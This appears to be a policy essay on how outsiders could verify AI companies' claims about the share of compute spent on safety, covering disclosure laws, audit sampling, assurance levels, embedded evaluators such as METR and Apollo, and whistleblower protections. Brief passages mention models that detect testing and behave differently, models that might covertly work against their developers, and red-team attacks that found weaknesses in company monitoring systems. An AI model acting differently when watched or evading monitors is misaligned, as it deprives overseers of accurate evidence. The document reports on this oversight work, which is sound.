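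Frontier developers other than Anthropic have stayed silent, perhaps because publishing a safety budget helps a company only if the public can compare and believe the figures. A company that spends 10 percent of its budget on safety gains little from saying so if a rival that spends 2 percent can choose a broader definition and announce 12 percent. A law could fix this by setting one definition for everyone.

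Companies would also try to fit other spending into that definition. US health insurers have had a similar rule since 2011. They must spend at least 80 percent of premiums, or 85 percent for large employers' plans, on medical care and improving its quality, and they must refund customers if they spend less. Some insurers counted part of their overheads, such as office space and marketing, as quality improvement. In 2022, the regulator responded by limiting the category to expenses directly related to improving care. AI companies would find it easier to relabel their work, since the same experiment can serve both safety and capability.

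A spending figure also measures resources used rather than results. Suppose company A uses 60 units of compute for monitoring and catches 80 percent of dangerous actions, while company B has a better method that uses 30 units and catches 95 percent. A ranking by safety share would put A first, and B could improve its position by wasting compute. This objection is serious if companies publish only the spending figure, but weaker if they also publish results, because readers could then see that B caught more dangerous actions with less compute.

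Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish exact amounts, but companies could still publish percentages of an undisclosed total, such as Anthropic's 6 percent. A regulator could also collect the amounts in confidence and publish only an industry average, although the public then couldn't compare companies.

Compulsory disclosure doesn't require companies to spend more, so it avoids some problems of a minimum budget. It could still change behaviour if executives moved chips from useful work that the definition of safety work excluded to less useful work that it included. The case is therefore stronger for disclosing several figures, such as compute for alignment research, tests and monitoring, than for disclosing one safety share. A company that moved work between categories to raise one figure would lower another, and readers could ask why.

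### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has reduced disclosure since 2025. President Trump's administration cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI developers share safety test results with the government, the Associated Press reports. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state AI laws.

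The executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the federal communications regulator to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress could override the states more securely by passing a statute.

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal statute in 2026, and the text leaked. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the draft would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. He thinks this would undo most of the AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. thezvi describes the draft as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because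 it would override so much state law.

The federal draft is awkward for Anthropic, which had supported California's SB 53. In his reply to critics, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the federal draft better. A single national rule is reasonable, since a company could otherwise face fifty definitions of the same safety figure, but it helps the public only if it requires at least as much as the state laws it replaces.

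Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws. When Wiblin commented on the draft, the company seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have "kill switches" to shut them down. The leaked text was a proposal to Congress with no legal force, so it left the state laws in place. If Congress passes a similar law before 2028, that law could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

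## How outsiders could check a claim about safety spending

Suppose an AI company has 600 units of research compute, as in the earlier examples, and announces that 20 percent of it, or 120 units, goes to safety, when the true figure is 90 units, or 15 percent. To expose the difference, an outsider would have to see the company's records, check whether they are complete, and be free to publish the answer. No outsider is publicly known to have done this at a frontier developer.

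| Check | What the checker sees | What a false claim has to get past | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the compute log | Single jobs and their purpose | People who read the code and question the researchers | Whether the log is complete |
| Bills and chip records | Total chip time, and roughly how much was training | A total that the company didn't write itself | What the research was for |
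| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Specialists with inside access | What the company withheld |
| Employees | What their own team asked for and received | Anyone willing to risk their job | Usually, the company-wide total |

### The records a company would have to keep

The software that assigns jobs to chips can record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long, but somebody has to add what the job was for. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute among the measures they propose, and note that companies still have to develop systems to classify it. Researchers should probably label a job when they submit it, before anyone knows whether the company will want a higher safety figure that quarter. If someone changes a label later, the company should keep the old label and record who changed it and why.

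Several of the other proposed measures would make a false figure harder to sustain. One is the number and seniority of researchers on each team, excluding people who build products or work in sales and law. Another is "capital share", which is compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and its capital share is 80 percent. Its research compute costs $8 billion, and a safety share of 20 percent comes to $1.6 billion. If 200 of its 2,000 researchers work on safety, each of them uses $8 million of compute a year, while the others use about $3.6 million each. An auditor would want to know the reason for this difference, which could be legitimate if, for example, the safety team runs many AI agents.

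Chan and colleagues suggest using time-tracking software to measure how far AI has automated research. The software would sort researchers' hours into categories such as writing code, attending meetings and reviewing the output of AI tools. Outsiders could use these records to check a claim about safety spending only if the company also recorded the purpose of the work.

They also suggest that governments confidentially collect figures on compute and capital share, possibly as industry-wide totals, though such a total couldn't confirm one company's claim of 20 percent.

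### Drawing 400 units from the log

An auditor doesn't have to examine every job. Suppose the auditor draws 400 units at random from a year's log, each representing the same amount of compute, and finds that 60 of them, or 15 percent, were safety work. The 95 percent interval is

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.035$$

or about 11.5 to 18.5 percent. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true share. The company's 20 percent lies outside the interval, so the claim fails.

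An auditor who samples at random must sample equal amounts of compute, such as single chip-hours. Suppose a company runs 40 safety jobs of one chip-hour each and 60 capability jobs of ten chip-hours each. Safety makes up 40 percent of the jobs but only about 6 percent of the compute, so sampling jobs would greatly overstate safety's share.

A company that knows which week the auditor will examine can schedule its safety experiments for that week. Even if it doesn't, the week may be unusual, which is a weakness of Anthropic's one-week estimate. Sampling from the whole year addresses both problems.

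Suppose the auditors can't agree on another 40 units, a tenth of the sample. Some come from training on human feedback, and some from an interpretability tool that a product team has started to use. The result then depends on how safety spending is defined.

| Disputed units counted as safety | Safety share | 95 percent interval | The claim of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% | Fails |
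| 6 of 40 | 16.5% | 12.9% to 20.1% | Just survives |
| 20 of 40 | 20% | 16.1% to 23.9% | Fits well |
| All 40 | 25% | 20.8% to 29.2% | Is too modest |

The company's claim holds if only six of the 40 disputes are decided in its favor. Sampling 1,600 units would reduce the margin of error at 15 percent from 3.5 points to about 1.75, but roughly a tenth of the units would still be in dispute. It would help much more if the company published its definition before the audit, including how it applies to hard cases, and if the auditor reported the share both with and without the disputed work.

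A single large training run can cause a similar problem. If half the year's research compute went into one run, about 200 of the 400 units will come from it, and one judgement about how much of that run was safety training could decide the audit's result.

The work is manageable. If an auditor spends two hours on each unit, reading the code and the project plan and talking to the researcher, 400 units take 800 hours, or four weeks for five people. Having two people sort every unit independently would double the hours and show how often they disagree.

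### Cloud bills and chips

An auditor who samples jobs from the log can't find jobs that were left out of it. The company with 600 units uses 90 for safety work and 510 for other research, so its true safety share is 15 percent. If it leaves 150 of those 510 units out of the log, the auditor samples from 450 units, of which 90 are safety work, and confirms the false claim of 20 percent even if the audit is conducted perfectly.

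The auditor therefore needs a total from somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their cloud providers have bills and usage records. Gan cites research which found that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules about large training runs. If the providers' records show 1,000 units, 400 of them for serving customers, the log should contain the other 600. If it contains only 450, the auditor will ask about the missing 150.

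This comparison is only approximate. A test for dangerous capabilities could look a lot like serving customers, since both involve running a finished model. The company could also say that the missing 150 units went to free users or its own office staff, which the auditor would have to check separately.

Providers' records are even less useful for identifying the purpose of research. As Gan notes, safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research than training is from serving customers, and genuine safety research can also advance capability. One team might use reinforcement learning to make a model more honest while another uses it to make a model better at programming. The provider would see only two training jobs and their sizes. Telling them apart requires reading the code and data, which customers pay providers partly to keep private.

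Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of the chips they use, so an auditor often has no outside provider to ask. The auditor could count the chips and read the electricity meters, but would need trustworthy records from the chips themselves to know how they had been used. Anthropic does have outside providers, but two of them, Amazon and Google, also own shares in the company, so they are not fully independent sources.

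### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The information it lists includes compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff, so such an audit would cover a claim about safety's share of compute. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

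The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. The last column below extends these levels to the claim of 20 percent.

| Level | Description | What it could mean for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and a starting point for frontier AI in general | The auditor checks the company's own summary of its compute |
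| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more non-public information and less reliance on what they say | The auditor draws a sample from the log and interviews researchers |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible; auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | The auditor compares the log with independent records |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors can rule out significant deception | The auditor can exclude a forged log or a hidden cluster |

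An AAL-2 audit should be enough to catch a company that labels too much of its work as safety work, which is probably how most inflated figures would arise. It wouldn't reliably catch forged logs. But forgery would need the help of several engineers, any of whom could later reveal it, and the company would be risking a great deal to raise its reported figure from 15 percent to 20.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. OpenAI's research leaders rank their projects every month or two, so a figure for safety's share of spending that an auditor confirmed in March could be wrong by June.

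A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, the paper proposes standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if audits became normal. These contributors also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.

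### What METR found in a survey of 16 people

METR has already checked a different kind of claim at Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

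Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

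METR found other weaknesses that more careful counting would not have fixed. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so employees who put the chance at 45 percent and at zero would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the threshold. METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research.

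A company could make the same mistakes with its compute. Suppose 16 research teams classify their own work, and the finance department asks the five with the lowest safety figures whether they overlooked anything. Every correction will raise the safety total, even if everyone is honest. An auditor would have to see both the first and final answers to notice this. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, though it had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard.

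The review of this one section took nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. Anthropic had the right to veto publication while the two organisations were piloting the process. It did not use the veto or ask for redactions, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. OpenAI has had similar control. In a note on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. When a company can veto a review, readers may never learn that it blocked one.

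### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

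Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms much closer to its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

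This arrangement is the most promising so far for checking a claim about compute. Allocation records aren't among the excluded items, so METR might already be able to see them if the risk assessment teams can. But METR's job is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, and nobody has publicly asked it to audit a budget. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

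Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An accounting firm with a similar tie to a client would face questions about its independence. If Faculty found that Anthropic had overstated the share of its spending that goes to safety, that would be easier to trust than a finding that it hadn't.

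The companies have some good reasons to be cautious. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to apply one definition of safety work at two companies.

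### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

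None of these assessments would check OpenAI's commitment to spend 20 percent of its compute on alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers among the resources OpenAI offers, but doesn't mention how the company allocates compute. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

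The terms would also limit how an evaluator could use what employees tell it. Suppose an alignment researcher tells Apollo that her team asked for 30 units of compute and got 5. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, so the researcher might never speak to Apollo.

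Outsiders also have little time. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. A random sample would suit such a small team, because three people can read 400 units themselves in about seven weeks.

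A court could learn more than an evaluator because a judge can order a company to hand over documents it would not share voluntarily. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. How OpenAI divided its compute seems relevant to that accusation.

### Employees who speak out

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge came from people who had worked there or knew the team. Employees are well placed to contradict a claim about their own team but usually less able to contradict a company-wide figure. A researcher whose team has hardly any chips can't rule out that another safety team has plenty.

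Employees who speak out may lose money or their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his OpenAI shares in 2024 so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked with outside organisations. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that another, Mikita Balesni, said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and that he denied sharing its intellectual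 property.

OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers described in their open letter. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers had written that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would also hamper an audit, because auditors depend on interviews.

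The law offers employees some protection, but mostly when they report to the authorities or to their own managers. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about violations of that law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These provisions cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who allocates chips might not qualify, even though they may know better than anyone that a claimed 20 percent is really 15. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law.

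If a company puts the 20 percent claim in a document for investors, employees can also report it to the SEC. Federal law protects them when they do, and the SEC can pay them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. These laws offer much weaker protection, if any, to someone who gives the compute log to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

Wiblin argues that objections from staff and investigations by journalists have achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because AI companies worry about losing talented people. This pressure requires no legal power to punish the company. But it depends on somebody knowing that the claimed figure is wrong, and a company can make that less likely by telling fewer people how it divides its compute.

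### Checking results instead

One objection to checking spending is that it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, which is what people want to know. A company can spend 20 percent of its compute on safety and waste most of it. Direct tests can also be quick, and they can find weaknesses that five people sorting compute logs for four weeks would not. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later did the same with OpenAI's monitoring, with a similar outcome.

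This objection seems right for safeguards that already exist, such as monitors. An evaluator with time for only one of the two checks should test the safeguards.

Results are much harder to check when the danger is rare or in the future. If companies released 30 frontier models without causing a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be nearly 10 percent per release at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Tests before release don't fully solve this, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, as Chan and colleagues note. Research into controlling future models has few results anyone can test today, so the compute and people a company commits to it may be among the best evidence available.

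Spending can also change before results do. METR recommended that Anthropic track its spending on the inputs to AI research as a possible early sign of faster progress. A drop in safety spending could similarly give early warning that safety work is declining. If the audited share of spending that went to alignment research fell from 15 to 8 percent in a year, the company's current models might still pass every test, but evaluators would have good reason to ask which projects had stopped.

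An audit of the 20 percent claim also tests whether the company tells the truth about something it can measure. If the company claimed 20 percent and the auditor found 15, outsiders should be more careful with its other unverified statements, including those about results. An embedded team could test safeguards for most of the year and spend a month on the compute log, but the contracts give the team no clear right to see that log.
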